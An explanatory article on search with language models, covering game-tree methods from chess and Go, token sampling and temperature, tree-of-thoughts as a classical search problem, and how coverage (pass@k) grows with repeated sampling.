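# Search with language models: sampling answers, scoring them, and why the idea is less exact than in games

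## How search works in games, and how a language model produces text

In computing, search means generating possible solutions to a problem, testing or scoring them, and keeping the best. A developer can do something similar with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes many answers, or beginnings of answers, to one request, a second program scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The vocabulary and several of the algorithms come from programs that play chess and Go.

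### Positions, moves and results

A game program works on positions. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), an early blueprint for such programs, defines a chess position as the arrangement of the pieces plus whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which determines who may still castle), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which determines one kind of draw). Given this information, the rules determine everything that can happen next.

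Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put the same idea formally. Every position $s$ has a set of legal moves $A(s)$. A function $f(s,a)$ gives the one position that follows when a player makes move $a$. The result is zero until the game ends, and then +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. From these pieces alone every position has an exact value under perfect play, $v^*(s)$, seen from the player whose turn it is. If the game is over, $v^*(s)$ is the result. Otherwise

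$$v^*(s) = \max_a \big(-v^*(f(s,a))\big).$$

The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the other player, and what is good for one is equally bad for the other.

A computer can work this out for tic-tac-toe. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs (Plaat, 2026), counts 5,478 legal positions. Chess has far too many possible games for a computer to do the same. Shannon estimated that each position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about a thousand ways for White to move and Black to answer. With 40 such exchanges in a game, that gives $10^{120}$ possible games. Go has even more, with around 250 legal moves per position and games of around 150 moves.

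### Minimax and the evaluation function

Since a program cannot read chess to the end, it looks a few moves ahead, estimates how good the positions there are, and works backwards. The standard way of working backwards is minimax. Here is a small case that Plaat works through, with one move by the program and one reply by the opponent. High scores favour the program. (The last column plays no part in minimax but becomes useful further on.)

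| Program's move | Scores after each of the opponent's three replies | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 | 4 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. The program plays B because it has the highest value. The two 6s are irrelevant because no sensible opponent would allow them. In deeper trees, the program takes the minimum at each of the opponent's turns and the maximum at each of its own.

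The program doesn't need every score in the table. Suppose it has finished with A and B and knows that B guarantees 2. If the first reply to C scores 1, C can be worth 1 at most, so the program can skip the other two replies. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the answer. It saves more work when the program tries good moves earlier. With ten moves per position and six levels of look-ahead, there are a million end positions, and by Plaat's formula a perfectly ordered search examines only about 2,000 of them.

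The scores come from an evaluation function, a rule that turns a position into a number without looking any further ahead. Some games have an exact one. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you can work out who wins with a short calculation on the pile sizes. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, so Shannon wrote an approximate one: 9 points for each queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with half a point off for each of several pawn weaknesses and a tenth of a point added for each available move. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra bishop, and White has six more available moves, the position scores 5 − 3 + 0.6 = 2.6. Shannon called the coefficients for pawn weaknesses and available moves rough estimates, and offered the formula only as an illustration.

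An exact evaluation of a chess position could take just three values (won, drawn, lost). An approximate formula gives a wider range of values, which indicate roughly how easy the win should be. The formula fails in predictable situations, such as halfway through an exchange of queens, when it puts White nine points ahead just before Black recaptures. Shannon's remedy was to apply the formula only in quiet positions and let the look-ahead deal with the captures. The program needs both, because the formula doesn't account for tactics and search without it would be too slow.

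### Monte Carlo tree search

For a long time this recipe did not work for Go, because there were too many moves and nobody had found a quick formula for judging who was ahead. Instead of using a formula, a program can play random moves for both sides from a given position until the game ends, note who won, and repeat this many times. Researchers call each of these games a playout or rollout. The average result is a crude estimate of how good the position is.

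It is crude because random opponents make bad replies. In the table above, an opponent who replied at random would make C look best, with an average of 4, although a competent opponent holds C to 1. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, deals with this by remembering what happened and steering later playouts accordingly. The program builds a tree of positions and keeps two counts for each, the number of visits and the number of wins. It then repeats four steps, typically 1,000 to 10,000 times per move according to Plaat:

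1. Select. Starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards, choosing at each point the move that currently looks most worth examining, until the path leaves the part of the tree built so far.
2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. Estimate how good it is, in the original version by a playout to the end of the game.
4. Back up. Carry the result back along the path, adding one visit to every position on it and one win wherever the side that moved there went on to win.

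The select step has to balance two aims, since a move with a good record deserves more attention but a move with hardly any record might be better. A common rule, UCT, gives each move the score

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $w$ is the move's wins, $n$ its visits, $N$ the visits to the position it starts from, and $c$ a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Take $c = 1$ and a position with 100 visits. One move has won 48 of 80 playouts, a rate of 0.60, and another has won 10 of 20, a rate of 0.50. Their scores are about 0.84 and 0.98. The next visit goes to the second move, despite its poorer record, because 20 playouts are not much to go on.

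The program chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule, applied from the opponent's side. As visits accumulate, a growing share of them follow the opponent's strong replies, and the average for a move like C falls towards its true value. As the number of playouts goes to infinity, the estimates converge to the values under perfect play. When time runs out, the program usually plays the most visited move. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, which may come from a few lucky playouts.

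### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, kept this basic method and used neural networks for two parts of it. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer tunes using examples. The first network, the policy network, takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from games between people on an internet Go server, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time in games not used for training. The second, the value network, takes a position and estimates who will win.

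A stage of reinforcement learning came between the two. In reinforcement learning, a program makes choices, receives a number (the reward) that depends on how things turned out, and adjusts its parameters so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely. Here the reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers trained a copy of the policy network this way by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. They then had this stronger copy play new games against itself and used those games to train the value network.

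The researchers first trained the value network on complete human games, and it memorised them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the training set held far fewer independent examples than positions. When the researchers instead used 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

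During a game, the policy network guides the select step. Each move's score is its average value so far plus a bonus, which is proportional to the policy network's probability for that move and shrinks as the move is visited more. At the evaluate step, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. The version that weighted the two equally won at least 95% of its games against versions with other weights. The policy network trained to copy human moves worked better in the search than the stronger one trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

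AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), simplified the design by replacing the two networks with one. This network has two outputs: a probability for each move, and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 for the expected result, with a draw counting as 0. AlphaZero used no human games in training and no random playouts in its search. The network started from random parameters and played itself, running 800 rounds of tree search for every move. After each game, training pulled $v$ towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the moves the search had visited most. The search plays better than the network alone, so learning to imitate it improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

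In a 100-game chess match, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a leading program that then used alpha-beta search and a handmade evaluation (it has since adopted a neural network too). AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suited their network partly because a network's occasional large errors tend to cancel in an average, while minimax selects extreme scores and so passes the largest errors up to the top of the search tree. They gave this explanation after the fact, and the match did not test it separately.

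### What the rules supply

The rules of a game are very useful to a search program, even one with "no domain knowledge except the rules." They let it list every legal move at each turn. AlphaZero's network gives some probability to illegal moves, so the program sets those probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. The rules also determine the next position, so the program can simulate a line fifty moves long and reach exactly the position those moves would produce on a real board.

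Games also give a result that nobody can dispute, and every estimate in the system can be corrected against it. Suppose the network outputs $v = 0.6$ for a position, meaning that the player to move should do well, and the player then loses. The result is $z = -1$, the squared error $(z - v)^2$ is 2.56, and training shifts the parameters to make that error smaller. Training used the results of 44 million games of chess in this way, with no human judge. One game does not prove much about one position, since a player can lose from a winning position by blundering later, but blunders become rarer over many games as the players improve.

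### How a language model writes

A language model is also a neural network. It takes text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. It handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or a few digits. A common word is often one token, while a rare one may take three or four. The model's vocabulary is a fixed list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

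A language model writes one token at a time. It takes the prompt (the text it has been given) and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end, or when it reaches a length limit. The probabilities come from training on a vast amount of existing text, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

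A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token $i$ has score $x_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible, with made-up scores of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
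|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it more evenly, but neither changes how the tokens rank. At temperature zero, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling.

This is why the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. At temperature 1, this toy model would name Sydney about one time in four. Longer texts vary more. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 90% at every step, only about one in 38,000 runs of 100 tokens would pick it every time. Each draw also changes the text on which all later probabilities depend, so two runs that first differ at the tenth token can end up with different methods and different conclusions. Temperature zero removes most of this variation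 but not always all of it, because the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. The model produces it token by token, like any other text, and the final answer depends on this reasoning, including any mistakes in it.

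Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a reward, and training makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more probable. The reward can come from a direct check, such as comparing a number with the known solution. Where no such check exists, it often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how good an answer is. Reward models commonly learn from examples in which people said which of two answers they preferred.

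## Stating a search problem for a language model

A developer who wants a language model to search for a good answer has to define the possible moves, the state that follows each move, and a way to judge the result. The rules of a game define all three exactly, but a request to a chatbot does not. Defining them is easy for some tasks and hard for others.

### The parts of a search problem

Computer scientists had a standard form for search problems long before language models existed. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, applies it to tree of thoughts, a family of methods in which a language model writes several possible next steps, a scorer rates them, and a program continues from the promising ones. (A scorer is anything that gives an answer, or part of one, a number or a verdict.)

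The classical form of a search problem has three essential parts: a starting state $s_0$, a successor function $O$ that gives the states one step away from any state, and a goal test $G$ that returns true or false. Many algorithms also use the cost $g$ of the path so far and an estimate $h$ of the remaining cost to the nearest goal. In route planning, the states are road junctions, $g$ is the distance driven, and $h$ might be the straight-line distance to the destination.

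The A* algorithm always continues from the state with the lowest $f = g + h$. Suppose one junction is 30 km into the journey and 50 km from the destination in a straight line, so $g = 30$, $h = 50$ and $f = 80$, while another route has already reached the destination in 75 km. The program can ignore the junction, because a road is never shorter than the straight line and any route through the junction must therefore be at least 80 km long. In general, if $h$ never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first solution that A* selects has the lowest cost.

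With a language model, the state is a text. It starts with the prompt $z_0$ and includes every step written since, so $s = [z_0, z_1, \ldots, z_t]$. Papers call each step a "thought", and a text that stops before a complete answer is a partial answer. To expand a partial answer, an ordinary program sends the whole text to the generator, the language model that writes continuations, and appends each reply to the text to make a new state. The generator has no memory of the tree, so the program stores the partial answers and decides which one to extend and when to stop.

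Sharon gives an example prompt for each job a language model can do in the search: suggest a next step, estimate how many steps remain, judge whether a text is a valid solution, and judge whether it is a valid partial solution. Where the task allows, ordinary code can do the last three jobs, usually more reliably.

The developer also has to choose the size of a step. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) recommends a step small enough for the model to write varied and sensible options, but big enough for a scorer to tell whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write coherently in one go.

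The classical definition leaves out the budget, meaning the total computation allowed, but with language models the budget matters from the start because scoring often means running a model too. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that one of Yao and colleagues' experiments involved about 70 partial answers for each small arithmetic puzzle. Each partial answer took four model calls, three of them for scoring, for a total of about 280 calls per puzzle.

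Counting calls can still mislead if the models differ in size. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field, suggest approximating the computation for one problem as

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{gen}}T_{\text{gen}} + 2P_{\text{score}}T_{\text{score}} + C_{\text{check}},$$

where $P$ is a model's number of parameters, $T$ the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{check}}$ the cost of outside checks such as running code. If a generator with 8 billion parameters and a scorer with 70 billion each process 10,000 tokens, the scorer accounts for about 90% of the computation.

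### Three tasks side by side

The Game of 24 is a puzzle in which you combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao and colleagues split the work into three equations and wrote down the remaining numbers after each one:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
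3. 4 × 6 = 24.

There are six ways to pick the first pair of numbers and at most six results for each pair, so there are at most 36 first equations. Each can be followed by at most 18 second equations, and each of those by at most 6 third ones, which makes at most 3,888 sequences. A short program could try them all without a language model. The puzzle is a useful example because a program can check every part of it.

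The table compares it with Go and with a task people actually give language models, writing a one-page summary of a long inquiry report. The "judge" in the last column is a language model prompted to grade answers.

| | Go | Game of 24 | One-page summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Empty board, Black to move | The four numbers and the rules | The report and the instructions |
| Later states | A position, with enough history to apply the rule against repetition | The equations so far | The paragraphs so far, or a whole draft |
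| Continuations | Every legal move | A few equations that the model proposes | A few paragraphs or revisions that the model proposes |
| Cost so far | None | None, or one per equation | None that is obvious |
| Estimate of promise | Expected result of the game | Whether the remaining numbers can make 24 | A judge's rating of the text so far |
| Goal test | A win under the rules | The result is 24 and each number appears once | Perhaps a judge's rating above a threshold |
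| Budget | Time per move | Model calls per puzzle | Model calls per summary, including repeated reading of the report |

Go does not quite fit this form because an opponent chooses every other move. The program cannot plan a complete path to a win, so it looks for a good next move.

The summary, unlike the other two tasks, requires a choice between treating unfinished pages or complete drafts as the states. If the states are complete drafts, each step revises the draft, which classical researchers call local search. A scorer can then evaluate the whole page and detect that it omits the inquiry's main recommendation. But if the first draft is built around the wrong theme, small revisions may never replace that theme. A program that works paragraph by paragraph can go back and try a different opening, but it has to judge each opening before the rest is written.

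### Where the language version is looser

A Go program gets the same list of legal moves every time it examines a position, but a language model may suggest different steps each time it is asked. Asked twice for a first equation from 4, 9, 10 and 13, it may offer 13 − 9 and then 4 + 9. Most proofs that a classical algorithm will find a solution if one exists assume a fixed list, so Sharon warns that they don't carry over to language models. A program that searches with a language model can never be sure it has seen every possible step from a state, but it can return to a state that gave nothing useful and try again.

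Wei and colleagues describe the same kind of search as deterministic, in the sense that once the program has chosen a step, the next text is the old text with that step added. Chance still affects which steps the program gets to choose from.

Those steps are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ lines of 20 tokens. The program can draw a few continuations separately or ask the model for a list in one reply. Yao and colleagues found that separate draws work better for long steps, such as paragraphs, and that lists work better for short ones, where separate draws tend to repeat each other. Sharon adds that lists from models trained to follow human preferences often cluster around a few likely ideas. If the model never proposes a step that the solution requires, the search cannot find that solution, even with a perfect scorer.

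Some of the proposals may also be illegal. Sharon gives an example from Blocksworld, a toy planning task about stacking blocks. Block A starts on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on B. The plan so far moves A to the table and then B onto A. The model now proposes moving A onto C, C onto B, or B to the table. The first looks like any other move but is illegal because B is on top of A. Checking the wording would not catch this, so the program needs a simulator that tracks where the blocks are.

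Different texts can also describe the same situation. In the Game of 24, you can write 13 − 9 = 4 and then 10 − 4 = 6, or the same two equations in the opposite order. Either way, 4 and 6 remain. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) defines the state as the remaining numbers, so both orders lead to one state. In Sharon's formalism they are two states, and a program may use extra computation to explore both. It could avoid this by comparing the remaining numbers, but there is nothing so simple to compare in a summary. One draft might open with "The operator ignored three warnings" and another with "Three warnings went unanswered". Whether these count as the same opening depends on how much it matters that only the first mentions the operator. Sharon lists reliable detection of such duplicates as an open problem.

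You may learn little about a task from the number of steps. Solving a Blocksworld problem takes a definite number of moves, but the number of steps in a summary depends on whether the developer counts sentences or paragraphs. In one method that Sharon surveys, a step can be anything from one line of reasoning to the rest of the solution.

This makes it hard to define a cost. A developer can assign every step a cost of one, assign every step a cost of zero, or use the model's own probabilities, so that a step with probability $p$ costs $-\log p$ and adding costs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. This last option favours short texts. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each cost 2.23 in total, while two steps with a probability of 0.4 each cost 1.83, even though each of those two steps is less likely. Dividing by length reduces the bias, but a low cost still only means that the model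 was likely to write the text.

For the Game of 24, the conference version of Sharon's paper lists a cost of one per equation, and the full version lists no cost. This difference doesn't affect the search, because Yao and colleagues' program only compares partial answers of equal length, and every solution has exactly three equations, since each equation turns two numbers into one.

The estimate also changes, because most tree-of-thoughts methods estimate the chance of success instead of the distance to the goal. For each partial answer in the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues asked the model three times whether the remaining numbers were sure to reach 24, might reach it or could not, and combined the replies into a score. Adding a chance of success to a cost would make no sense, since higher is better for one and worse for the other. Taking $-\log$ of the chance makes lower values better, as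 with a cost, but the result still doesn't measure distance, because a partial answer can be one step from the end and almost certainly wrong.

Sometimes the model only votes for the best of several options, which ranks them against each other but not against options elsewhere in the tree. None of the methods in the full version of Sharon's survey has a program calculate the estimate from an explicit model of the task. Some methods run A* on language-model reasoning, but their estimates can exceed the true remaining cost, so they lose A*'s guarantee of finding a lowest-cost solution.

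The last part is the goal test, which takes one line of arithmetic for the Game of 24. Developers don't always use that check. For example, *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a language model whether a finished answer is correct. Mathematics problems often have an exact answer that the program cannot look up. In three of the twelve entries in Sharon's full table, researchers judged success by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. That is a fair way to measure results, but nobody has the reference answer to a new problem, so the program could not use it to decide when to stop.

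For a summary, the goal test might be a score of at least 8 out of 10 from a judge. Yao and colleagues had a model grade the coherence of short passages five times each, and the standard deviation of a passage's scores averaged about 0.56. Scores of 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8 vary by about that much, and a passage with those scores would pass the test twice and fail it three times.

Many procedures for open-ended tasks have no goal test. In the same experiment, the model wrote five plans and voted for one, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. The program returned the winning passage because there were no steps left, whether or not the passage was good.

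### What the score estimates

A Go program's estimates are also uncertain. Halfway through a game, its network might output 0.6 on a scale from -1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), meaning the player to move should win about 80% of the time. The number may be badly wrong, but it estimates the result of the game, which the rules define. This could be the result under perfect play or the result when two particular programs play on, and both are well defined even if nobody can calculate them. In the second case, you can check the estimates by letting the programs finish many games from positions rated 0.6 and counting how often the player to move wins.

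The estimate in the Game of 24 also has a definite right answer, because the remaining numbers either can make 24 or can't. The scoring prompt in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* gives the model 5, 7 and 8 as an example of numbers that are "likely" to reach 24, and explains that they are in a reasonable range. This rating is wrong, because no combination of the three makes 24. Anyone can confirm this by trying every combination, since there are at most 108.

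Suppose one judge gives a summary 7 out of 10 and another gives it 5. It isn't clear what would show which score is right. You could have the first judge grade the summary 25 times and average the scores, which would reduce the random variation from 0.56 to about 0.11 if the gradings are independent. The average would be a more precise estimate of the score that judge tends to give with that prompt, but it wouldn't establish whether the summary is good.

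A score for a summary can have a definite meaning if someone first defines what it measures. For example, it could predict how many of ten set questions about the inquiry a typical reader could answer after reading the page. The prediction might be poor, but you could check it by testing some readers. A reward model trained on people's choices between summaries also has a definite target, which is to predict the summary those people would choose. But they may choose a well-written page that leaves out an important finding.

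A program can test some requirements for a summary exactly. It can count the words, check that every quotation appears in the report, and reject drafts that fail. But it needs a definition of a good summary to choose among the drafts that pass.

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when the finished answer can be checked reliably, and that it usually adds little to open-ended tasks without such a check. This fits the argument above, but the size of a gain on an open-ended task is hard to know because researchers need some measure of quality to detect it.

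### Three uses of the word "search"

People disagree about which procedures count as search, even when all these parts are written down. In its broadest sense, the term covers any method that samples several answers and selects one. The simplest example is best-of-n, which samples $n$ complete answers, called candidates, and returns the one with the highest score.

The best argument for using "search" broadly is that these methods spend more computation on a problem without retraining the model. Sutton's influential essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) calls search and learning the two most important ways of using large amounts of computation. His examples of search include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and the later success in Go, though he doesn't define the word. Wei and colleagues draw a useful distinction between the two: learning changes the model's parameters and affects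 its later answers, whereas search uses scores to guide work on the current problem and leaves the parameters alone. By this distinction best-of-n is search, and it also fits the classical form, as a tree with a single level.

It is unclear which methods count as search. Yao and colleagues treat an ordinary chain of thought as a special case of their tree, one with a single branch. If that is search, so is every answer a language model writes, and the word no longer distinguishes one method from another. Wei and colleagues use the word inconsistently. They generally describe methods that use extra computation on an answer as search, but recommend re-ranking a few samples or taking a majority vote as alternatives to search when search isn't worthwhile.

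A stricter usage reserves "search" for programs that branch over partial answers and use a scorer to decide which to extend. Sharon's formalism is closest to this. The stricter usage is justified in practice because a program that can score partial answers can abandon a bad start early. In the Game of 24, rejecting a first equation avoids up to 108 completions, whereas a best-of-n program generates a complete answer before it can detect the mistake. Many questions that classical algorithms address, such as which path to extend next, also arise only when a program keeps several unfinished paths.

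However, the strict use of "search" excludes repeatedly revising whole drafts, even though classical researchers have long treated local search as search. Wei and colleagues include tree searches in which each state is a complete solution and each step rewrites it.

People also say a model searches when it tries something, rejects it and tries something else within a single chain of thought. In the Game of 24, it might write that 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, that these cannot make 24, and that it will go back and start with 13 − 9. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) describes an early attempt to have a model solve the game this way, without an outside program to manage the tree.

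In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began describing problem solving as search through a tree of partial solutions. In this sense, someone who solves a puzzle on scrap paper and crosses out failed attempts is searching, even if no one else keeps track of the attempts. A language model's text can also contain partial solutions, judgements about them, and returns to earlier points, so there is a case for saying that the model is searching too.

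Backtracking in a single chain of thought differs from backtracking in a tree-of-thoughts program. When the program abandons 4 + 9, it sends the generator the original four numbers again, without the failed attempt. In a single chain of thought, the failed attempt stays in the text and can influence every later token. No separate program checks that the model has returned to the right numbers, or that it hasn't tried the same equation before. Experiments are needed to find out how well models backtrack under these conditions, because text that reads like a search doesn't show this.

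## Sampling many answers and measuring how often one is right

A search over complete answers starts by producing candidates, most simply by sending the same prompt to the generator many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each maths or programming problem and counted how many problems had at least one correct answer. The models they used are now old.

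### Choices in producing candidates

How many answers to sample depends mostly on price. Sampling many answers together costs less than requesting each one separately, because the computer can process the prompt once and reuse the result. It can also be cheaper to sample a weak model several times than a strong one once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. The better choice of model depends on the task. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model solved more problems from the maths benchmark MATH than the 70-billion-parameter version did with the same amount of computation, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

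Raising the temperature helps when the correct answer is not the most likely one. If a higher temperature lifts the correct answer's probability from 1.6% to 18.6%, as it did for Melbourne in the toy example, the chance that at least one of 20 samples is correct rises from 27% to 98%. But a high temperature does more damage in a long solution. If each of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of being acceptable, all 100 are acceptable 37% of the time. At 97% per token, this falls to 5%.

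Samples from one prompt are independent, so they can all run at once and are easy to analyse. A developer can also vary the prompt, for example by suggesting a different method each time, or share results between parallel attempts.

### Coverage and how to estimate it

Coverage is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, and papers often call it pass@k. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, all $k$ independent samples fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

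$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$, one sample usually fails, but 50 samples include a correct one about 92% of the time.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Suppose you draw 10 samples, find 2 correct, and want to estimate pass@5. Putting $p = 0.2$ into the formula gives 67%, but this method gives too low an answer on average. When the sample makes $p$ look too small, the estimated failure rate rises by more than it falls when $p$ looks too large by the same amount. Brown and colleagues therefore use an unbiased estimator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021. With $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, it is

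$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a random group of $k$ of the samples contains no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 samples from the 10, and 56 of them use only wrong answers, so the estimated chance that at least one of 5 samples is correct is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. For a whole benchmark, researchers average this figure over the problems.

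Some tasks give a numerical reward instead of a pass or fail. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures performance on these tasks by the expected reward of the best of $k$ samples, which equals pass@k when the only rewards are 0 and 1.

### Why coverage can climb slowly

Averaging over problems changes the shape of the curve. For example, a benchmark might have two problems, one with $p = 0.5$ and one with $p = 0.001$.

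| Samples per problem | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

A single problem with $p = 0.25$ would also start at 25%, but 20 samples would almost certainly include a correct answer. Here, going from 10 samples to 100 adds only about four points, because 10 samples almost always solve the easy problem and even 100 rarely solve the hard one.

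Real benchmarks show the same slow climb. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best published single-attempt result was 43%. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems over 10,000 samples. Models from another family, Pythia, solved none of those problems even with 10,000 samples each. Where coverage did rise, a power law often fitted it well:

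$$-\log(\text{coverage}) \approx a k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. If $b = 0.5$, drawing ten times as many samples divides that share by about three, for instance from 10% to 3%.

This was puzzling because the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially. With $p = 0.05$, it is 7.7% after 50 samples and 0.6% after 100, and every further 50 samples divide it by 13. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. After $k$ samples, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. Taking ten times as many samples solves many of these but leaves the harder ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate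 follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of problems near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their account on Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the distribution of success rates had the required tail of very hard problems. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) also derives a power law, but from a model of memorisation, so a good fit to the curve is weak evidence of its cause. Schaeffer and colleagues' account has the advantage that they measured the success rates directly.

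### Correct answers by guessing

Coverage counts a lucky guess as a success. The answers in AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times per problem would get about 23% coverage.

Guessing can do better than this when some answers are more common than others. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) compared repeated sampling with guessing from a list of answers ordered by how often each occurs in the training set. They tested both methods on MATH and on Entity Questions, a set of factual questions. They found that for some but not all of the language models, guessing from the list did as well as repeated sampling or better, with far fewer attempts.

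Brown and colleagues have some evidence that their models did more than guess. They read 105 chains of thought that reached the right answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and judged over 90% of them valid. Even on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 chains they read were valid, one was invalid, and the other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. But this covers only five hard problems from an easy benchmark, and guessing could matter more at 10,000 samples on MATH.

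*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) defines an alternative measure, Cover@τ, as the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. With τ = 0.2, a problem that the model gets right 3 times in 100 doesn't count. This removes most lucky guesses, but it also removes sound solutions that appear rarely, which are useful to anyone with an exact checker, a scorer that applies the task's own definition of success. Lucky guesses are hardly a concern for formal proofs, since anyone is unlikely to guess a complete proof.

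### Varying the plan

Many samples may contain few different ideas. Suppose a model chooses a workable approach to a programming problem 2% of the time and the same unworkable approach otherwise, and always implements its chosen approach correctly. Fifty samples will include a solution 64% of the time, and on average 49 of them will repeat the same mistake. If the model could list ten different approaches, including the workable one, writing one program for each would be enough to find a solution.

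In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) tested how much the idea behind a solution matters. They took 75 problems that GPT-4o-mini solved sometimes but not always, had it write five solution sketches for each, and sampled 25 programs from each sketch. For most sketches, nearly all the programs passed or nearly all failed. In another test, they gave the model a short description of a known solution, and descriptions as short as ten tokens raised its success rate significantly.

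Their method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the idea before any code exists:

1. Ask the model for observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. Form every combination of at most two of them, including none. Four observations give 11 combinations.
3. Ask for new observations based on each combination, and combine these in the same way.
4. Have the model turn each combination into a strategy in plain language. Then tell it that the strategy is wrong and ask for another.
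5. Translate each strategy into pseudocode (an outline of the program) and then into Python.

The observations don't have to be true, because they are meant to lead the model to different strategies. Here are the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

| Model | 1 sample | 200 repeated samples | 200 PlanSearch samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
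| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
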